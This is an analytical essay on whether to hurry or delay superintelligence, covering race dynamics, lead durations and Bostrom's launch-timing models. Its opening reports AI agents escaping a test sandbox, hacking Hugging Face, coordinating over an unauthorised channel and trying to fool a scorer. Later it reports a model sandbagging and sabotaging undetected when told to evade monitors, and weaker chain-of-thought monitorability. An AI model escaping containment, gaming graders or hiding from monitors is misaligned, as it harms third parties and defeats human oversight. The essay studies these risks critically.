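In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

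OpenAI learned a good deal from this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible and to agents that almost never gave up. The company had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating during training, which may have taught them to cheat more. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, which it had not applied to the tests, can make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

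Part of the harm fell on other people. The agents took private data from Hugging Face and gained access to some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI reported significant expense and delays to its research, including pauses in training, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

An internal team at OpenAI had already noticed some of the behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security alert followed on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. The Decoder notes that METR had published a report in May on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI had about eight weeks of direct experience with the problem before it grasped what had happened. The value-of-time argument assumes that people act on what they see, but here more time with the system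 was of little use until something went badly wrong.

Supporters of an early start could reply that it is better to have such a scare while AI is still weak enough for people to survive it. Alexander described this argument in 2023, noting that moving fast might lengthen the time between the first frightening event and the first truly dangerous systems. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot", but one of the outside investigators warns in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it "might be the last one we get".

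The exchange condition leaves out harm of this kind. Each month with advanced systems carries some risk of it, so the condition should subtract the expected monthly harm from w. If a takeoff month is worth 10 and brings expected harm of 4, the three extra months in the earlier example are worth 18 instead of 30, which is well above the 6 given up for them. If the expected harm is 8 a month, the trade only breaks even. A modest chance of an irreversible catastrophe could outweigh any amount of learning.

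### Which lessons carry over to stronger systems?

Some of the lessons from July depend on the AI being unable to do certain things. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on those tests. That monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The outside investigators used the same kind of record to work out why agents had joined the attack. Anthropic's team searched its agents' reasoning for cheating and found it in 2.4 percent of about 1,600 attempts.

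In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. By the measures in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also reported that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor because it was less likely to reveal misconduct. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide.

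In March 2026, OpenAI reported that 13 reasoning models mostly failed to control their own reasoning even when told to (Bishop 2026, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*). Six months later, this reassuring result about one generation of models had become unreliable. On OpenAI's measure of this ability, Forkast gives scores of 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, developers will very probably no longer be able to rely on reading a model's reasoning as they do now.

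Design choices may speed this up. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more reasoning that isn't written out. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

Lessons about how people run organisations should last longer. Whatever model it is testing, a company will benefit from knowing who may stop a test, giving its agents only the access they need, and not rewarding them for cheating. Even these lessons have limits, because a stronger model will find weaknesses in an isolated environment that the previous model missed. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

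Experience with weaker systems is least informative about how an AI would behave if it could overpower its supervisors. Researchers can study models that lack this ability or models that falsely believe they have it, but either way they must judge how far the results apply to a model that does have it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers in most sciences can rely on later experiments to correct such judgments, but AI researchers cannot safely do so in this case.

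## Does an early start bring a lasting lead?

Some supporters of an early start care more about who builds superintelligence first than about how fast AI grows. They argue that its first owner could set the terms for everyone else, so a country or company with good intentions should hurry. This argument holds only if the lead lasts long enough for the owner to use it.

### The case for being first

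In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a national lead in AI could be decisive. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists could do decades of weapons research in a few years. He compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had far better technology than Iraq. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if takeoff is fast.

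He also thinks a lead would make the United States safer from its own AI. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by spending six months in the middle of takeoff on safety checks. A country only two months ahead would not dare slow down. He doubts that a treaty would hold, because either side could break it with a secret crash programme. He would rather offer China a deal once it can no longer win. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays. That gives him a financial interest in the subject but doesn't make his argument wrong.

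The United States government has moved in a similar direction. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that in late 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Since January 2025, official policy has been to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, and the White House called its action plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. But dominance in AI does not have to mean reaching superintelligence first, since, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a country can keep a general technological advantage without entering that race.

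Anthropic applies similar reasoning to companies. If others are going to build powerful AI anyway, it would rather have cautious developers at the frontier than leave it to everyone else. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the funder Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that some rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and find it easier to recruit.

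These arguments support being ahead, which is not the same as starting early, because a country can also widen its lead by delaying its rival. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand is that American labs stop China from stealing their secrets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists export controls on chips among the policies his company has supported.

Hurrying may also widen a lead by less than the time it saves, because rivals copy and respond. Suppose the United States reaches superintelligence six months sooner, and the resulting race brings China's date forward by four months. The American lead grows by only two months, while everyone has six months less to prepare.

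### What a lead is worth on different curves

Under exponential growth, a lead of L months makes the leader's systems

2^(L/T)

times as capable as its rival's, where T is the doubling time in months. A three-month lead at a four-month doubling time gives a ratio of about 1.7. On METR's measure, the leader might have a model that can handle 12-hour tasks while its rival's can handle 7-hour ones. The ratio stays the same for as long as the growth rate does. A two-month lead gives a ratio of 1.4 and a two-year lead gives 64, which is why Aschenbrenner cares so much about the difference.

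On other curves, the same lead can become more or less valuable over time. The table uses the invented curves from earlier, with each period lasting four months, to compare a leader with a rival three months behind.

| Months since the leader started | Ratio, exponential | Ratio, logistic | Ratio, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
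| 24 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 27 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |

On a logistic curve, the rival catches up as growth nears the ceiling, even if the leader never pauses. On the hyperbolic curve, the lead makes little difference for most of two years, then becomes very large within a few months. The competitive case is therefore strongest if AI can keep speeding up its own development, which nobody has yet shown. If AI made research ten times faster, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace, or a ratio of 32 between leader and rival.

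Even so, the rival would reach every level three months after the leader unless someone stopped it. Capability has no natural scale, so a ratio of 4 doesn't show that the leader could win a war. A lead is decisive only if the leader can use those months to stop its rival from following. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence could use sensors to find hidden nuclear submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles. But someone would have to build the sensors and drones first, so a leader with only a few months would probably have to rely on hacking, which he also mentions.

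### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's early start gave it one long lead. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

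Those figures make companies' leads look shorter than they were, because they count models rather than companies. When OpenAI replaced its own best model, that counted as a change of leader even though OpenAI stayed ahead. In the table Epoch AI published with the finding, OpenAI's models held or shared first place from April 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook them in November. The ranking also depends on tiny differences. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June. That 0.3-point gap is about a week's progress at the recent pace, and the interval around each score is more than 11 points wide.

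The lag is also short for developers further back. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best models anyone can download had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. At 15 points a year, 8 points would take more than six months, so the two figures don't quite agree, but both imply a lag well under a year. The best Chinese model of May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. With a four-month doubling time, a six-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 2.8. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the one Aschenbrenner wants.

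Supporters of racing can reply that these leads date from a time when people still did most AI research, and that developers may have better models they haven't released. Both points are fair, and a future leader could still pull away, but so far an early start has not been enough to keep rivals far behind.

A lab that joins the frontier can also speed up other developers. In an online exchange in 2023, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought AI timelines forward by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later without a competitor. The critic thought the figure might be higher, since each release attracts more money and talent. A defender of careful labs replied that releasing a product months earlier does not bring transformative AI forward by the same amount, because the main developers already had enough money to work at nearly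 full speed. Earlier releases also alerted policymakers sooner. But the defender admitted having worried much more about this acceleration in 2022, before ChatGPT started the rush.

### A model of the race

A close race can also make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins. A less capable team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions.

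The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when

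s·e/μ = 1/n

so each team chooses s = μ/(e·n), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. More teams and more enmity lead to less safety. A higher μ leads to more, because ability then matters more than cutting corners.

Working through the paper's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of ability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
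|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has less reason to be careful. Still, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because more teams then make it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win.

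The model partly supports Aschenbrenner. When every team knows all the capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to 1. With e at 1, a lead of 0.1 means a 90 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.5 means 50 percent, so a wider lead allows more caution. But AI developers can follow each other's progress on public rankings, where leads are short, and the model predicts little caution under those conditions. An early start that attracts more competitors makes this worse.

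In the model, teams choose their safety levels only once and cannot make agreements, and the first working AI determines the whole outcome, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which changes would make a race safer.

### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the national case and argue that they count against it. People who want the United States to race must believe that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack American data centres before the project was finished, even at some risk of a wider war.

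Katzke and Futerman consider three ways an American project might avoid a Chinese attack, and doubt all of them. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but its size would make it hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

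They also argue that a decisive lead makes losing control of the AI more likely. If capability grows gradually, other countries have time to catch up or intervene, so a lead is decisive only if capability jumps. A jump would leave very little time to develop ways to control the new system. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give a few people overwhelming power inside the United States, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

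Other critics think preparing for this race increases the danger. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps bring that struggle about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make war a more likely result of a crisis over Taiwan, which is central to AI chip production.

If racing is this dangerous, countries have a good reason to hold back together. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose, adapting their illustrative payoffs, that each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should do the same when

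10p > 2p + 1·(1 − p)

which is true when p is above one in nine. Trust therefore doesn't have to be anywhere near complete.

That threshold is low because a country gains little by racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above one half. If it got more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about this payoff, because he thinks a leader with enough time could win and remain in control of its AI.

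Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't build it, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building it to 5 percent, holding back would be safer.

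### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also expects countries to attack threatening AI projects, but argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could hack a data centre's power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Putting data centres underground would add years to construction and would not stop hackers or disloyal staff.

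*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because neither side could check that the other was complying. It also rejects an American Manhattan Project for AI, because satellites could easily spot it and China would not wait for it to succeed. If the paper is right, an early start cannot bring a lasting lead in superintelligence, because a rival will disable any project that gets too far ahead. The likely result is a stalemate in which superintelligence arrives later.

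Deterrence may be less stable here than it was with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but a country using this strategy must strike before its rival succeeds, relying on its own judgment of whether a training run is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree in advance on how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that it risks escalation and could become unstable.

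The threat may also not be credible. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China got the bomb. That history weakens Katzke and Futerman's warning about war, since a country may prefer living with a dangerous rival to attacking it.

### If only one side holds back

Supporters of racing can accept much of this and still object that a developer that pauses alone gives its rival the lead. The pause delays the next major capability by no more than the length of the developer's lead. If a company is three months ahead and pauses for a year, its rival reaches that capability only three months later than the company would have, and is then ahead for nine months. If the rival is less careful, the pause may have made things worse.

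This calculation assumes that the rival doesn't depend on the leader. Situational Awareness observed in 2024 that some Chinese models were close copies of American designs. If followers learn from the leader's published work, they will also slow down when it pauses, and the delay will be longer, though nobody knows by how much.

The objection is a good argument against a long pause by a single developer, but a weaker reason to hurry, because a company can stay near the frontier without trying to bring AGI forward. A lead also makes AI safer only if the company that holds it is willing to use it to slow down. The critic who guessed at Anthropic's effect on timelines doubted that a careful company would do so, since it has to attract investors and staff who want it to win. The defender replied that leading firms in other industries have often supported rules that slowed them down.

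Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, but he did not propose that Anthropic slow down alone. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to bring in authoritarian countries as far as possible.

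## How much risk of catastrophe would an early start be worth to people alive today?

The remaining reason for an early start is medical. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that could cure disease and reverse ageing would save more people the sooner it arrived. But it could also kill everyone, and Bostrom tries to work out how much of that risk would be worth taking and how long to wait for it to fall.

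He takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. In his models, transition risk is the one-off probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Background risk is each person's yearly chance of dying from something else before the launch.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. It may also be worth waiting for a better surgeon, if the patient can live that long. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which other writers have used, because people who refuse to play Russian roulette are safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die.

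### Launching now or never

The simplest model has two options, which are to launch immediately or never to launch. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom rounds the average remaining life to 40 years. After a successful launch, he assumes that everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

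(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence cured some diseases but did little about ageing, remaining life might rise only to 60 years. The limit would then be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends on very long lives after success. Doubling remaining life to 80 years would justify a risk of up to 50 percent, and 200 years would justify up to 80 percent. Bostrom has said that he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Better lives also raise the limit, to 98.6 percent for 1,400 years and 66.7 percent for 60 if each year after success is worth two ordinary years.

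An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. Suppose only one person in ten gets a 1,400-year life and everyone else still has 40 years. Average life expectancy after success is then 176 years, which would justify a risk of up to 77 percent. But nine people in ten gain nothing from success, so any risk makes them worse off.

A similar problem arises if the risk stands for the expected share of humanity that dies, as Bostrom allows in a footnote. One critic pointed out that the calculation would then favour killing 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent very long lives, which nearly everyone would find horrifying. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under the stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97 percent. He said it does not show that such a high risk is acceptable, and that it ignores important matters such as how gains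 and losses are shared. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the expected results are the same.

The critic answered that the more elaborate models have the same problem at lower percentages. This seems right, because those models also add up expected benefits without accounting for who bears the losses. The distinction between killing people and letting technology develop helps only to a limited extent, since launching a system with a known chance of killing everyone is also an act.

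Failure could also be worse than death. Several readers worried about a future in which a few people, or the AI itself, keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were bad enough to cancel out 1,400 good years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. In that case, people could accept a higher chance of misaligned AI than of extinction.

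### How long to wait

A developer who can make the system safer has the third option of launching later. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The transition risk p falls at a continuous rate r, here 10 percent a year.

Delay has three effects on expected life, each measured per year of delay:

- The risk falls by r·p, and each unit of risk removed saves 1/m₁ years, so the gain is r·p/m₁.
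- People live through the delay, which adds 1 year.
- They die at the rate m₀, and each death gives up a chance of 1 − p at a life of 1/m₁ years, so the loss is m₀·(1 − p)/m₁.

At the best moment to launch, the gains equal the loss:

r·p/m₁ + 1 = m₀·(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

With these numbers, p* is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent. Waiting longer is better only above that level, because below it the deaths during further delay outweigh the gain in safety.

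The risk after t years is p₀·e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today. Setting this equal to p* gives the length of the wait:

t* = (1/r) · ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

Bostrom derives the same formula in Appendix A of his paper by writing out total life expectancy and finding its maximum. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives a wait of 10 · ln(0.5/0.194), or about 9.5 years. His table gives 9.4 years because he cuts the risk by a tenth each year, equivalent to a continuous rate of about 10.5 percent.

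Here is what happens in this example if the launch comes at other times:

| Years until launch | Transition risk | People alive today who are still alive | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 700 years |
| 5 | 30% | 88% | 866 years |
| 9.5 | 19% | 79% | 899 years |
| 15 | 11% | 69% | 867 years |
| 20 | 7% | 61% | 807 years |
| 40 | 1% | 37% | 536 years |

Launching immediately is a serious mistake in this example, but the exact length of a delay matters much less. Launching after 5 or 15 years instead of 9.5 reduces life expectancy by less than 4 percent.

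### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The speed of safety research affects both the risk worth accepting and the time it takes to get there. This table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50 percent:

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 3% | 44% | 4.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
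| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when the risk of catastrophe falls by about 7 or 8 percent a year. If the risk falls very slowly, waiting a year saves fewer people than die during that year, so launching at once is better. If the risk falls very fast, waiting until it is much lower is worthwhile but doesn't take long.

A low initial risk favours launching soon. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom finds that the best wait is zero for an initial risk of 5 percent, 8 months for 20 percent, and almost 14 years for 80 percent. His table gives 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, but this is a mistake, since his formula gives about 31 years.

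Very long lives after success matter less here than in the choice between now and never, because p* cannot rise above m₀/(m₀ + r), however long those lives are. With the original numbers, that limit is 20 percent. If risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, assuming a billion years of life instead of 1,400 shortens the wait by only a few months, though one critic complained that it would justify launching immediately in nearly every case. The assumed length of life matters more when it is short. The wait is about 11 years for lives of 200 years and about 20 years for lives of 60.

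The assumed death rate makes a bigger difference. A constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, gives the right average remaining life but overstates how many people would die during a delay of a decade or two. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most deaths come in old age, so most people alive today could survive a ten-year delay. If the rate averaged 1 percent as today's population grew older, the risk worth accepting would fall from 19 percent to about 8 percent, and the wait would grow from 9.5 years to nearly 18.

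### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year, and 1,400 years are exactly 35 times as good as 40. Few people think about their lives this way, so Bostrom adds three adjustments. The table shows their effect when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

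| Model | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Launch once risk is down to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Discount the future by 3% a year | 44% | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Make life after success twice as good | 72% | 25% | 6.7 years |
| Add moderate risk aversion | 61% | 21% | 8.4 years |

Discounting greatly changes the first column. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary 40-year future is worth about 18. A patient person and an impatient one could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether launching with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe was better than never launching.

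In the pure life-extension model, discounting always lengthens the wait, because most of the benefit of success is far in the future. If life after success is much better, discounting shortens the wait, because an impatient person also wants the better life to start sooner. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good.

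The prospect of a better life after success justifies a shorter wait, but only up to a point. On these assumptions, even if that life were infinitely good, it would still be worth waiting until the risk fell to about 34 percent, because waiting would improve people's chance of getting it.

Risk aversion lengthens the wait further. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He represents this by making the value of a lifespan x proportional to x^(1 − γ), where γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. With γ at 0.26, his main figure, doubling a lifespan makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so such a gamble is worth taking only if the chance of death is below 40 percent.

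The figure comes from studies of how people value length of life, but it implies a greater willingness to risk death than many people would show. Suppose someone would accept at most a 7 percent chance of death to double their remaining life. Their γ would be about 0.9, and they should accept at most a 30 percent chance of death for 1,400 years of life instead of 40, even without discounting. No study has tested how people value lives of 1,400 years, so nobody knows which figure is better.

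### Testing before launch

In the models so far, developers know how dangerous their system is. In a later version, Bostrom supposes that the system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers test the system, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk.

One test of this kind is good at identifying very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing between fairly safe ones. Suppose developers think their system's risk is equally likely to be 5 or 95 percent. If the system passes, they should be 95 percent confident that its risk is 5 percent. If they instead thought 10 and 20 percent were equally likely, a pass would raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to 53 percent.

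Testing improves the outcome in all eight of his scenarios, though it does not always delay the launch. In one, it moves the average launch from 3.9 years after AGI to about 5 and cuts the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, the launch comes two years sooner and the risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Testing helps because developers can launch quickly after good test results and wait after bad ones, instead of using one date for every case.

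Testing works only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans. A company that has announced a release date or is afraid of losing to a rival may run the tests and ignore the results. OpenAI's staff received a security alert before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue.

### Speeding up and then pausing

Bostrom also divides the time before launch into a phase before AGI exists and a phase when developers have AGI but have not deployed it widely. In line with the value-of-time argument, he expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the second phase.

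In one of his scenarios, risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years of the second phase, then at 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. If the risk is 50 percent when AGI arrives, it drops to about 35 percent in the first four months and to 26 percent a year later. It then takes another five years to fall to 20 percent. The best pause therefore lasts 1.3 years, ending when progress slows.

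If developers could also choose when AGI arrives, they would often do better to hurry. Suppose the first phase would normally take five years, with risk falling by 5 percent a year. Following that schedule and then pausing for 1.3 years would mean launching after 6.3 years at a risk of 20 percent. Skipping the first phase but keeping the pause would mean launching five years earlier at a risk of 26 percent. In the model, about 12 percent of people would die during those five years, so the additional 6 points of risk are worth taking.

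Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but it doesn't apply in every case. If the initial risk in this scenario is 95 percent, the best plan is to keep the normal schedule and then pause for five years, because the slow progress before AGI is also worth having.

The case for hurrying also depends on the exaggerated death rate. At a realistic rate of about 0.8 percent a year, roughly 4 percent of people would die during the extra five years, which is less than the 6 percentage points of risk added by hurrying. The slower plan would then give someone alive today a better chance of reaching a successful launch, though discounting would still count in favour of the faster plan.

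Speeding up is also a bad plan if the pause never happens. If developers deploy AGI as soon as they have it, the faster plan means launching at a 50 percent risk, compared with 39 percent on the normal schedule. At the original death rate, hurrying gives someone alive today a better chance of reaching a successful launch only if the probability of the pause is above about 55 percent. A company that hurried because it feared its rivals might find it especially hard to pause once it had AGI.

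Bostrom recognises that the pause could go wrong. For instance, a premature pause might make people less willing to pause later, a temporary ban might become permanent, or people might keep postponing the launch. The model itself does not have this last flaw, though one reader suspected that it might still recommend waiting three years when someone repeated the calculation a year later. Its launch date depends on the current level of risk, which would have fallen by then.

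The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. Near-AGI systems could help terrorists make biological weapons or make a major war more likely. They could also speed up medicine, but Bostrom expects clinical trials to delay most of the benefit, so he thinks a sudden rise in death rates is more likely than a sudden fall. In the scenario above, if AGI arrives with an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the best pause is 6.3 years. Doubling the death rate shortens it to 2.6 years. If medicine had already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a discount rate of 1.5 percent.

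Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is without superintelligence. The omission is important because, in his own example, people who expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years could wait 50 years for safer AI at a smaller risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today. Other readers asked why he had ignored cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them. He agreed that progress in either field would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that very few people have signed up for cryonics.

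### Who gains from an earlier launch

A launch date that is best for the average person may be bad for many individuals. In the basic example, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls just below 50 percent, which takes less than a month. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years, until the risk falls to about 14 percent. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose in a catastrophe.

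Many ethical views give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Since old, sick and poor people tend to gain most from an early launch, Bostrom thinks these views favour launching sooner. He finds that although people in poor countries are younger on average, they have fewer years left than people in rich countries because they die earlier.

The conclusion depends on who counts as worst off. An 80-year-old has little time left but has already had a long life, while a 20-year-old might die in an AI catastrophe without having had one. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer brings little benefit. That view would favour a significantly later launch, because the young would have much more to lose than the old would have to gain.

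He rejects the view, arguing that people see little value in extreme old age mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, in one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but weaker evidence that a second or tenth century of life would be worth as much as the first.

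### What people want besides longer lives

Many people would refuse to risk their children's lives to extend their own. Bostrom considers such feelings but thinks they roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might want to delay AI for her grandchildren's sake while they might want to speed it up for hers.

That may be true of concern for relatives, but people care about other things too. Some want humanity to continue after they die, or want to live in a world they understand. Others dislike the idea of radically longer lives. A view that counts only existing people could still include these wishes, since existing people have them. The models leave them out because they measure only the length and quality of people's own lives.

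This is one of the main complaints of the mathematician Olle Häggström in *Full speed ahead!* He thinks that if someone asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to the age of 1,000, most would reject the question, and few would name even 1 percent. An advocate of the models could reply that people are confused about what is good for them, but he regards acting on that reply as extreme paternalism.

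Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anyone launches superintelligence, though he does not demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. His objection exposes a weakness in the surgery comparison, because a heart patient accepts a risk only for themselves, while a company that launched superintelligence would impose one on eight billion people, most of whom it had never asked. A dying person who would gladly take the risk has not consented to waiting either, but that does not give a company the right to decide for everyone else.

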